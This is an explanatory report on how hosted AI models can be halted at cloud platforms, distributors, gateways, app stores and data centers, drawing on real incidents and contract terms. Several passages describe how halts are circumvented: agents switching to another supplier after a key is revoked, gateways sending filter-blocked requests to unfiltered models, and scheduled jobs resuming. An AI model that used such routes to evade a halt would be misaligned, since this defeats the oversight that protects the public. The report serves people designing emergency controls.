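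Halting a region can mean closing the address customers connect to or stopping the chips there. Each workspace on Claude Platform on AWS belongs to one AWS region, and the customer connects to an address in that region. Under the default setting, though, Anthropic can send the request to any data center it operates worldwide. Closing the address in Ireland would therefore cut off the workspaces there without necessarily stopping any chips in Ireland. Bedrock has a similar option that processes a request in a different region from the one where it arrived. A government that wants to stop its residents using a model needs to close the address, but stopping computation on its territory requires halting the chips there.

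A customer can get around some of these halts by switching services, because Claude Platform on AWS uses separate capacity from Bedrock and Anthropic's first-party service. Suspending the customer's whole AWS account would presumably stop both AWS offerings, since they depend on AWS for sign-in.

Customers can also halt their own use of a model. Since October 2025, AWS has enabled most Bedrock models by default, although Anthropic's still require a usage form. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) explains that an organization's administrators can block models through access policies. On Claude Platform on AWS, a customer can set a monthly spending limit, and requests fail once spending reaches it. The spending figures can lag by about two hours, so the limit acts too slowly to be much use in an emergency.

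### Who can spot misuse

A company has to detect a harmful customer before it can cut them off, and on Bedrock, AWS does the monitoring. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS stores content that filters flag for up to 30 days. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it stores all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read whatever the filters flag. AWS does not share any of this stored content with the developers, so Anthropic and OpenAI depend on AWS both to find abusive Bedrock customers and to cut them off.

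The developers still have some influence over the monitoring. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some require customers to allow human review before using their models. But eligible customers in the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention until 31 December 2026, so until then AWS has no stored traffic from them to search for misuse.

From 16 June 2026, AWS's terms explicitly let it notify Anthropic of metadata in requests to Anthropic's models, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in terms of service. Metadata is information about a request, not its main content. Anthropic might spot an odd pattern of use from it without seeing what anyone asked, and could then ask AWS to investigate.

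On Foundry, Anthropic's safety systems flag content and Anthropic can review it, even when the model runs on Microsoft's machines. Anthropic can therefore find and cut off an abusive customer without waiting for Microsoft. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry because of how it handles data. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to customers who need AWS to be the only company processing their data, so the customers with the strictest privacy rules may end up on the platform where the developer has the least control over halting the model.

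### Terms for suspension and retirement

Whether AWS warns a customer in advance depends on the problem. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Removal and Service Suspension* summarizes a clause in AWS's terms that lets AWS notify a customer about prohibited content and allow two business days to remove it before acting. AWS may act without prior notice if the content is illegal, threatens the service or is subject to a legal order. When its abuse detection finds a possible violation on Bedrock, AWS may email the customer with questions, and it can suspend a customer who doesn't reply. A customer who has done nothing wrong could therefore lose access because nobody reads the account's registered email address.

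Anthropic's commercial terms also apply to Claude Platform on AWS. The suspension clause, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, lets Anthropic suspend service if the customer breaks its rules, if the law prohibits the service, if providing it would become materially more expensive, or if a vendor cuts off something Anthropic needs to serve the customer. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses in any of these cases, so under this contract customers would bear their own losses if a cloud company cut off Anthropic's service.

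For the ordinary retirement of a model, the published notice is far longer:

| Offering | Notice before the model ends | Minimum time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, models launched before 7 September 2026 | At least 6 months | 12 months |
| Bedrock, most models launched since then | 6 months | Any earliest end date on the model's information page |
| Bedrock, some models launched since then | 45 days | Any earliest end date on the model's information page |
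| GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock | OpenAI's own notice period | None specific to Bedrock |
| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic's own schedule | Anthropic's own schedule |

Both the developer and AWS take part in retiring a model on Bedrock. For older models, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* explains that the developer moves a model to "Legacy" status and AWS then notifies customers. New customers can no longer adopt the model, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. After at least three months, the developer may raise the price. AWS removes the model on the end date or soon after. This process takes half a year and is the closest thing to a published procedure for a developer to ask AWS to stop a model.

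AWS doesn't necessarily retire a model on Bedrock in every region at once. It retired Claude 3 Haiku in its main US regions and several others on 10 September 2026, but scheduled the retirement in Canada for 27 November, 78 days later. In Canada and five other regions, the listed dates for Legacy status and retirement were only 31 to 43 days apart, not the six months AWS promises, though AWS may have warned those customers earlier in some other way.

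Bedrock's end dates can also differ from the developer's. Claude Opus 4.1 stays on Bedrock in three US regions until 8 January 2027, while Anthropic lists it on neither Claude Platform on AWS nor Foundry. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers the newer models, a customer can keep a model after its end date under a private arrangement with the developer. To confirm that an old model has stopped, someone would have to check each platform and ask about private arrangements.

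These policies cover very little about emergencies. For GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS adopts OpenAI's terms, including exceptions to the notice period for safety or compliance. AWS mentions no such exception for other models in its lifecycle policies, though its broader terms may well include one. Google Cloud does have special revocation procedures for Claude Fable and Mythos. Long notice periods don't prevent a sudden halt. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in the month of its release, so nobody could have had even 45 days' notice.

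The contracts between the developers and the cloud companies would matter most in an emergency. The full operating agreements do not appear to be public for Anthropic's arrangements with AWS, Google and Microsoft, or for OpenAI's with Microsoft and AWS. Customers can read their own terms, such as those in which Anthropic (2024) contracted directly with users of Claude on Vertex AI. An unpublished agreement might oblige AWS to take down a model within an hour of a request from Anthropic, or it might leave the decision to AWS. It might also let AWS act first and tell Anthropic afterwards. Depending on these terms, the time needed to halt a model on Bedrock could differ by days.

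### One repair on three platforms

Anthropic's repairs in September 2025 provide a rare measurement of how long a change takes to reach cloud platforms. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One was a routing error that sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long texts.

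The error began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it much worse. The effect on the cloud platforms was smaller, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished 12 days later on its own platform and Vertex AI, and 14 days later on Bedrock.

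The two extra days on Bedrock are few compared with the first 12, and most of the delay would have occurred even if Anthropic had sold Claude only to its direct customers. Anthropic doesn't explain why Bedrock finished last. AWS may have had to install or approve the new software, or the work may have been less urgent because few requests were affected.

This was a repair to a service that mostly worked, and engineers had to check it on several kinds of chip. A halt needs much less checking, so 14 days is a poor estimate of how long AWS would take to remove a dangerous model. The episode does show that platforms can finish the same change on different dates, so a developer that has fixed its own service can't assume the cloud platforms have the fix too. On 9 September Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, declared two quality bugs resolved and listed only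 Anthropic's own services as affected. The routing fix took another nine days to reach all of Bedrock.

The other two bugs never reached the cloud platforms. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and came from a faulty setting that Anthropic had sent to its own servers with Google's TPU chips. Anthropic undid that change on 2 September, eight days after making it. The other came from a fault in the software that prepares programs for TPUs. The same model can evidently go wrong on one route while it works properly on the others, and halting it on every platform would then cut off many customers for no benefit.

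Detection took longer than some of the repairs. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't start the investigation that found the bugs until late in the month. Its tests didn't catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. A fault on Bedrock could be even harder for Anthropic to investigate, because it can't see the conversations stored there.

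### Google's red button

The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 shows how fast a cloud company can change its own systems when it hurries. The fault was in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google's interfaces is authorized and within quota. Google had added a feature to it on 29 May, along with a "red button" that could switch the feature off. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the system, spread worldwide within seconds and made Service Control crash in every region.

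Engineers finished rolling out the button about half an hour after they found the cause. They spent half of that time preparing it, even though it already existed. A prepared halt of one model on a cloud platform would probably take about as long, and an improvised one would probably take longer.

Pressing the button didn't restore everything at once. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google's report as reposted by Ventrata, a company that relied on the service, describes smaller regions recovering first. The large us-central1 region in Iowa took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes. So many copies of Service Control restarted there together that they overloaded the database they all needed, and engineers had to slow the restarts down. A company that halts a popular model could face a similar overload when it brings the model back.

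Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the system for posting notices. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed too. Ventrata started its public log 42 minutes into the outage, just after Google finished rolling out the button. A developer that needs a cloud company to halt a model during an outage like this should have a phone number for reaching the company that doesn't depend on its cloud.

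Google also showed, by accident, how quickly a cloud company can stop nearly everything. A bad entry in its permission system blocked requests around the world within minutes, and the careful correction took much longer. Google then promised to roll out such changes gradually and to make Service Control let requests through if a check fails. Both are sensible protections against outages, but they mean that breaking the permission check will no longer stop traffic. A deliberate global halt will therefore need its own tested switch, exempt from the gradual rollout.

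A smaller incident involved the Gemini models, which Google both develops and hosts. On 27 February 2026, a faulty configuration change disrupted the Gemini interface on Vertex AI from 04:37 Pacific time. According to Google Cloud (2026), monitoring alerted engineers 17 minutes later, and they took another 101 minutes to restore the service by reverting the configuration and adding capacity. Google didn't need another company's approval. On a platform that resells someone else's model, any time spent on requests and approvals would add to delays like these.

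### Microsoft cuts off a military unit

The best-documented case of a cloud company halting service to one customer took about seven weeks, and the technical step seems to have taken almost none of that time. On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some of the unit's services.

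| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the article |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | *The Guardian* publishes its investigation | 0 |
| 15 August | Microsoft announces a review | 9 |
| 25 September | Microsoft announces that it has disabled the services | 50 |

After 41 days, the review was still going on. Microsoft did not publish how long it took to disable the services, but cloud companies routinely suspend customers' subscriptions, and doing so probably takes minutes or hours. Microsoft spent the rest of the 50 days finding evidence and reaching a decision.

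Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation, so staff examined financial statements, internal documents and messages instead. They found support for parts of the article, including evidence about the unit's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith thanked *The Guardian* because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. A cloud company that promises not to read its customers' data will often have to learn about misuse from outsiders.

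Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. In a letter published in October in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025), several rights groups asked the company to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses. The dispute was about the scope of the halt, since Microsoft could have cut off the whole ministry about as easily as it cut off a few subscriptions.

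The unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, before Microsoft acted, according to *The Guardian*'s reporting, carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment. A quicker cutoff could have disrupted the move, but it could also have locked the recordings inside Azure or destroyed evidence, depending on how Microsoft did it.

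Microsoft could have shortened the delay by suspending the AI services while it investigated, since a suspension would have been easy to reverse and would have left the stored data in place. Suspending a customer that turns out to be wrongly accused does real harm, particularly if the customer is, for example, a hospital. But this customer was accused of mass surveillance, and Microsoft could pause the named services separately, so a suspension would probably have been justified.

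## Products, gateways and app stores that pass the model on

Many people use frontier models through products whose makers don't run the models. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from the Microsoft subsidiary GitHub, lets users choose among models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. When a programmer picks Claude and asks for a change to some code, Copilot adds the relevant files and sends the request to a supplier of the model under GitHub's account. GitHub's filters check both the request and the answer for harmful content.

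GitHub names three hosts for Claude: AWS, Anthropic and Google Cloud. OpenAI's models run at OpenAI and on Azure. Kimi K2.7 Code is an exception because GitHub and Microsoft run it themselves on Azure, using weights that its developer, Moonshot AI, has made public. They could therefore unload those weights. GitHub only distributes Claude, so it cannot unload Claude's weights.

### What a distributor can switch off

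A distributor can refuse requests from its own customers, and it often lets their administrators turn the model off too. In Microsoft 365, which includes Word and Excel, an administrator can turn off Anthropic's models for the whole organization with one setting. Microsoft leaves that setting off by default in the EU, the UK and a few neighboring countries. In Copilot, business customers get Fable 5 only if they enable it.

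A distributor can end all its customers' access to a model at once by removing it from the menu, as GitHub, Notion and Netlify did with Fable 5 in June 2026. It can also close its account with a supplier, which ends its access to every model it buys there. A model may still remain in the product if the distributor can get it from another supplier. GitHub, for example, could in principle stop buying from Anthropic directly and still get Claude from AWS.

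The model keeps running on the supplier's servers in all these cases, so a programmer who loses Claude in Copilot can still use it in Anthropic's own app. A GitHub feature still in preview also lets large customers use their own API keys to connect Copilot to Anthropic, Bedrock and other suppliers, so a company could probably keep using a model in Copilot after GitHub had dropped it.

A distributor may not be able to stop an answer that has already started. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to models from many companies, warns that some hosts, including Bedrock and Google, don't support cancellation. If the customer disconnects partway through an answer from one of these hosts, the model keeps writing it and the host charges for it.

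### Planned retirements and inherited failures

GitHub announces weeks ahead when it will retire models from Copilot. On 31 July 2026, it said it would remove six models, four of them versions of Claude, on 1 September. It suggested a replacement for each and warned company administrators that they might need to enable the replacements first. Individual subscribers on annual plans kept Claude Sonnet 4.6, so GitHub could still reach that model after it stopped offering it to everyone else.

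Distributors can move the date of an ordinary retirement, even at short notice. On 1 May 2026, the day GitHub had planned to retire Claude Sonnet 4, it postponed the retirement to 6 May. The delay probably did no harm, since nobody had called the model dangerous.

GitHub depends on upstream providers for some of the models in Copilot, so a provider's fault can disrupt them. On 16 July 2026, Copilot users got errors from Fable 5 between 17:33 and 22:04 UTC. According to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026), the error rate averaged 1.4% and peaked at 30.85%. GitHub attributed the errors to an upstream provider and advised users to choose another model. Copilot recovered after the provider resolved the fault.

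GitHub posted its first public notice at 21:05, about three and a half hours after the errors began. Most requests still worked, which may explain the delay. A complete withdrawal would be far easier to notice, but a supplier that halted the model for only a few accounts might produce a similar pattern.

Fable 5 failed in Copilot again on 29 July, for just over two hours. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) reports a peak failure rate of 21% and again attributes the failure to a supplier. GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) covers another failure the next morning, and GitHub reported one more on 1 August. GitHub closed each of these last two incidents in about an hour or less.

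GitHub names three hosts for Claude, but these failures suggest that it had no automatic backup for Fable 5 at the time. After the incident of 29 July, GitHub said it was adding "endpoint redundancy", which presumably means more than one address for the same model. This should make Copilot more reliable, but halting Fable 5 at one host would then no longer halt it in Copilot.

### How fallback works

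When a model stops responding, a product or gateway with fallback goes through roughly these steps:

1. The supplier returns an error. On 12 June 2026, Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. When Anthropic cut off access, the script received a 404 error, the web's standard code for something missing, with a message recommending Opus 4.8.

2. The software looks for another host of the same model. OpenRouter does this by default when a host is down or has reached its rate limit. It moves any host with a significant outage in the past 30 seconds to the back of the queue. Among the others it favors cheap ones, weighting each by the inverse square of its price, so a host that charges $1 is about nine times as likely to come first as one that charges $3.

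3. If every host fails, the software tries another model. OpenRouter does this only for customers who have listed backup models in advance. It works through the list once and, if they all fail, returns the last error.

4. The new model answers and the task continues. OpenRouter's response includes the name of the model that answered, though a user of the finished product may never see it.

Some products avoid the error by checking the suppliers first. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* explains that the "Auto" setting considers each model's current health and availability. Auto chooses only from models that the customer's administrator allows, so within Copilot an administrator's ban on a model should still apply when Auto switches models.

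The product's maker can also choose the replacement model for all its customers. In June 2026 Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, moved every agent and workflow that used Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, with no downtime and nothing for customers to do, according to Spiro (2026) in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. This is a vendor's account of its own service, but the switch is simple enough to be believable. When Fable 5 returned, the agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless their owners switched them back, so a temporary halt can change which model people use long after it ends.

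The replacement may come from a different company. In September 2025, Microsoft added Claude to Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, and set agents built on Claude to switch to OpenAI's GPT-4o if an administrator disabled Anthropic's models. Disabling the models would therefore address an administrator's worries about how Anthropic handles data, but it would not stop the agents.

Fallback software generally treats a deliberate halt like a breakdown, so a gateway might move requests from Bedrock to the same model at Google within seconds. Even if the developer withdraws the model from every host, the gateway can switch to a different model.

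Whether that is a problem depends on the reason for the halt. If the halted model is unusually good at hacking, moving its users to a weaker one removes most of the danger. But halting one model will barely interrupt a fraud campaign that a dozen models could support.

Refusals can also trigger a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, programs that call its newer models can have Anthropic rerun a request on another Claude model, within the same call, if a safety classifier declines it. Anthropic recommends a replacement according to the type of risk, and for some types it recommends none, so the refusal stands. Rate limits and server errors don't trigger this option. Customers can name up to three replacements themselves, but Anthropic decides which models they can choose from.

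A gateway has no reason to keep to that list. OpenRouter can switch to another model when a content filter blocks a request, and it suggests trying an unfiltered model next. This is useful when a filter blocks harmless work, which does happen, but it also lets a customer arrange in advance for requests rejected by one company to go to a model with weaker safeguards. A refusal that arrives as an ordinary answer may not trigger the switch.

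The gateway can also fail as a whole. In August 2025, a database outage took OpenRouter's routing down for about 50 minutes. Its customers presumably lost access to every model they reached through it, while those models stayed available to everyone else.

### Agents and scheduled jobs

An agent can often keep working after it loses access to its model, because the program that runs it keeps the record of the conversation and can pass it to a new model. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* describes how Hermes, the company's agent program, switches supplier and model in the middle of a session, for example when a sign-in fails. If a supplier revokes the API key of a harmful agent built this way, the agent may switch to a competitor and continue.

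The handover can itself cause errors. For example, if the model stops just after the agent sends a payment, and the record doesn't yet show it, the next model might pay again. When OpenClaw, another agent program, retries after a failure, it keeps the finished work and tells the agent to inspect interrupted actions before repeating them. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the model following the instruction and on the payment being visible somewhere.

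Agents also wait out short interruptions. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, retries up to 10 times after a temporary failure, with increasingly long pauses, before it shows an error. A very brief halt might therefore look to the user like a slow reply.

Scheduled jobs are easier to interrupt but harder to end, because each run starts whether or not anyone is watching. If the model is missing and there is no fallback, the run fails, but the schedule remains. According to Spiro, Cosmic's scheduled agents log the failure and skip that cycle. A harmful job could fail every night for three weeks and then resume, without anyone's involvement, when the model returned. Whoever halts a model because of a particular job should also make sure that somebody deletes the job.

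The company that runs an agent's jobs can stop the agent whichever model it uses. On 9 July 2026, for example, a fault in the system that supplies machines to GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, delayed or stopped some jobs for Copilot's cloud agent (GitHub, 2026), even though the fault did not involve the models.

The job service that runs a harmful agent is often a better place to halt it than the model. Halting it there affects far fewer innocent users, and the agent can't get around the halt by falling back to another model. This works only if the agent runs on somebody else's service. If a user runs it on a computer at home, the companies whose accounts it uses, such as its email provider or bank, may be better placed to stop it.

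### App stores and the DeepSeek removals

An app store controls whether people in each country can find and download an app. Once installed, a chatbot app sends requests directly to the developer's servers, and the developer's website works without the store. Removing an app from the store therefore mainly limits new users.

Two removals in early 2025 followed this pattern. Both involved DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide, and both began when a privacy regulator asked how the company handled personal data.

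| | Italy | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's inquiry | 28 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 |
| Who removed the app | DeepSeek, by its own account | DeepSeek, on the regulator's recommendation |
| New downloads stopped | By 29 January | 15 February, 6 p.m. |
| Installed apps | Still worked | Still worked |
| Website | Still open on 30 January | Stayed open |
| Next step | Order on 30 January to stop processing Italians' data | Downloads resumed on 28 April |

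In Italy, the DeepSeek app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores less than 24 hours after the data protection authority, Garante privacy, announced its request for information. Xinhua's *Italy removes DeepSeek from Google, Apple app stores* (2025) attributed the removal to Italy, but Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that DeepSeek wrote on 29 January that it had removed the app from the Italian stores itself. DeepSeek also claimed that it had never entered the Italian market and that European data law didn't apply to it.

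When the authority checked on 30 January, the website was open and registered users could still use the service. New registrations were limited, but DeepSeek blamed that on cyberattacks. The authority then ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. To comply, DeepSeek would have had to block them from using the website and the apps they had already installed, which went much further than removing the app from app stores. DeepSeek denied that the law applied, so the authority could not count on its cooperation. Blocks by network operators were another possible way to enforce the order.

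DeepSeek accepted a recommendation from South Korea's regulator to suspend its service while bringing it into line with the law, according to The Korea Times' *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance* (2025). The regulator had found that the service was sending user data to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and judged that compliance would take considerable time.

The suspension applied only to new downloads, although the problem was how the service handled its users' data. *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (Associated Press, 2025) includes an estimate that DeepSeek already had about 1.2 million smartphone users in South Korea in late January. These users could still send DeepSeek their data, and the regulator could only advise them to delete the app or keep personal information out of it.

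Nam Seok, an official at the regulator, said there was no appropriate measure the company could take for people who already had the app, and that blocking was difficult because of the nature of the internet. The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reported the remarks. This seems too pessimistic. DeepSeek ran the servers, so it could have refused requests from South Korean accounts and network addresses. Some users would have got around the block, but it would have stopped many others.

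The app returned to the South Korean stores on 28 April, 72 days after the suspension, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that DeepSeek had by then revised its privacy policy and accepted some of the regulator's recommendations. The loss of new users may have given it a reason to do so. DeepSeek took the app down itself in both countries, so neither case shows how fast Apple or Google would act against a developer that wanted to keep its app in the store.

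## Data centers, leased chips and electricity

A hosted model runs on chips in a data center, and the data center's operator can stop those chips without the developer's help. Such a halt can be very fast. The operator can easily cut off a whole customer or room, but usually can't single out one model.

A single site may involve four parties: the owner of the building, the company that rents out the chips, the developer that runs models on them (the tenant), and the electricity supplier. One company often fills several of these roles. The table shows what each party can typically do when all four are separate companies.

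| Party | What it can stop | What it can see of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Power, cooling and network lines to a room or the whole building | Electricity use and heat in each room |
| Chip-rental company that runs the machines | Any machine, or its network connection | Billing records and how heavily the customer uses the hardware |
| Tenant developer | Any model or job on the machines it rents | Everything |
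| Electricity supplier | The grid supply to the site | The site's total electricity use |

If the owner disconnects the network, users lose access to the model at that site almost immediately. But the chips keep running, and an agent could continue any work that doesn't need an outside connection. Cutting the power stops that work too but destroys some evidence, so cutting the network is often better when the harm is happening outside the building.

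Anthropic has a contract with Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of Anthropic's stock market filing, $34.9 billion of the commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic would therefore depend on the building's owner, with whom it may have no contract.

Anthropic also leases chips that it places in dedicated facilities. The company that owns leased chips may have no part in running them. The owner can repossess the chips if the lessee stops paying, but that requires legal work and physically removing the hardware, so it is little use in an emergency.

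### What the chip-rental company can see

Much of the thinking about this layer goes back to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that companies that rent out computing power should help governments enforce AI rules, roughly as banks help enforce money-laundering rules. The companies would protect the models on their machines, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers say they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules.

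Heim and colleagues rated how feasible each job was with the tools of the time. They rated cutting off a customer's account, which these companies already do, as highly feasible. They found that a company could not cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, though they thought technical work might change this.

A chip-rental company has billing records and basic data on how its hardware is used. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably enough to distinguish training a large model from serving one to many users, and to estimate how much computation the customer had done. So the company might see that Anthropic is answering many requests without knowing whether Fable 5.2 or Haiku 5.5 is answering them. To stop Fable, it would have to ask Anthropic to do so or shut down everything Anthropic runs on its chips.

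The provider could also reduce the customer's share of the machines while it investigates. That would slow all the customer's models, but it would be easier to undo than a complete cutoff and would do less harm if the suspicion is wrong.

The 2024 analysis treats the owner and the operator of a data center as one company. This describes Amazon or Google more accurately than Lambda, which rents from a landlord. Heim and colleagues also warned that a developer could split its work among several providers to avoid scrutiny. They wanted providers to report in a standard way so that someone could combine the reports and see the whole workload.

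More recent work suggests that recognizing particular models from outside was still difficult in 2025. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grades possible controls by how ready the technology is. Data center controls, such as limits on the connections between chips, get the top grade, which means they face no technological hurdles. Software that monitors AI tasks or analyzes the code customers run gets the lowest grade, which is for methods without a working prototype, and customers may find it easier to get around.

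A contract could solve part of the problem without new technology. The tenant could agree to keep a current list of which machines run which models, and to give it to the landlord in an emergency. The landlord would have to trust the list, and the developer can move models between machines within minutes. But even a slightly outdated list would let the landlord shut down selected machines instead of the whole building.

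### The Colossus lease

In 2026 Anthropic rented a data center from SpaceX, a competitor whose owner, Elon Musk, publicly claimed a right to take it back. SpaceX, a rocket company, had merged with Musk's AI developer xAI in February. Under the deal, announced on 6 May, Anthropic would get the entire capacity of the Colossus 1 data center near Memphis. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) puts this at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, available within the month.

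Anthropic needed the chips because its usage and revenue had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and it had planned for tenfold growth. Musk said SpaceX could spare the chips because it had already moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites another explanation from Bloomberg, that network delays and mismatched chips had made Colossus 1 hard to connect to SpaceX's other data centers.

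Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would rent chips to AI companies that took the right steps to be good for humanity, and that it kept the right to take the chips back if Anthropic's AI acted in ways that "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) called this a kill-switch clause, but both Fortune and Euronews (2026) noted that the condition was not in the press release and might not be in the contract.

SpaceX described the contract two weeks later, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The passage contains no condition about harm to humanity.

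For now, the public evidence for a right to reclaim the chips over harm to humanity is Musk's post, though the agreements themselves could still contain such a right. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX told staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, on 1 June that it did not have to publish the agreements. One reason it gave was that either side could leave after 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences".

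On 28 May, Musk described the contract as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on both sides, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. He was probably describing the shortest time the lease could last, and 2029 was when it would end if neither party left early. SpaceX's final prospectus, published in June, specified that neither party could give notice during the first three months, which together with the 90 days' notice makes about 180 days.

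The terms have changed since:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Capacity or price | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Announcement | Over 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 | Not published |
| 20 May | SpaceX's first public filing | $1.25 billion a month | 90 days after notice |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | About 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and 2 | About 180 days after the start |
| 26 October | Anthropic's filing | About $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity | April and May 2027 |

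In early December 2026 the lease was still in force and growing. It consisted of several agreements whose initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either party can give 90 days' notice. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029, though IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) describes this as a ceiling that the parties can reduce or cancel under certain conditions. In November Musk said that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, more than 30 times the original deal's capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026).

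A right to end the deal on 90 days' notice would be far too slow for an emergency. SpaceX could physically shut the site down in minutes, but unless the contract allows this, Anthropic could sue for breach. SpaceX would also lose a great deal of income. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company now earns more than half its money by renting computing power to those two customers. Musk has also promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026).

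A clause letting SpaceX take back its rented chips if Claude causes harm would be hard to apply, even if it exists. SpaceX probably can't see what Claude is doing on the chips, so it would most likely learn of the harm from the news or from Anthropic. Someone would then have to decide whether the harm was bad enough, and SpaceX would be a poor judge because it sells a competing model. If SpaceX did take the chips back, Claude would still be running in other companies' data centers.

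### Why closing one site rarely halts a model

Anthropic has spread its models across many sites and suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, lists agreements with Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. When one site closes, the developer's gateway can send that site's requests to the others, and users notice only if the remaining chips can't handle the load.

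A hypothetical developer has 100 units of capacity, and its customers are using 80. If it loses a site with 15 units, the remaining 85 are enough to serve everyone. If it loses a site with 30 units instead, it has 70 left and is 10 short of demand, so one request in eight goes unserved.

| Capacity lost | Capacity left | Demand | Share of requests unserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 85 | 80 | None |
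| 20 | 80 | 80 | None |
| 30 | 70 | 80 | 1 in 8 |
| 60 | 40 | 80 | 1 in 2 |

If the remaining capacity is less than demand, the unserved share of demand is 1 − (remaining capacity ÷ demand). Cutting this developer's service in half would require closing sites with 60% of its capacity.

Real developers have less spare capacity at busy times. If demand rises to 95 units in the busiest hour, losing the 15-unit site leaves about one request in ten unserved. The remaining sites also need the model's weights in memory and software that runs on their kind of chip before they can take over the work.

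A shortage of this kind usually leads to rationing. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic rationed use of Claude before the Colossus deal. Use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when Europe and the Americas are both at work, counted more against subscribers' limits. People could still use Claude during those hours, but the heaviest users reached their limits sooner.

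The developer also decides which models get the remaining chips. If a dangerous model accounts for 20 of the 80 units of demand, the developer could stop its other models and keep that one running at full strength until someone had closed sites with more than 80% of the developer's total capacity. A developer that wanted to help would withdraw the model at its own gateway, which is faster and affects nobody else. Closing data centers therefore makes most sense when the developer refuses to act or has lost control of its systems, and it requires a complete list of the sites.

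Losing a landlord can be much worse than losing a site. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, about half of it on short-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX received about the same amount, $5.0 billion, from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. Short-term capacity costs significantly more than long-term capacity, so SpaceX probably supplies well under half of Anthropic's chips, though its share could easily be closer to 30% than to 15%.

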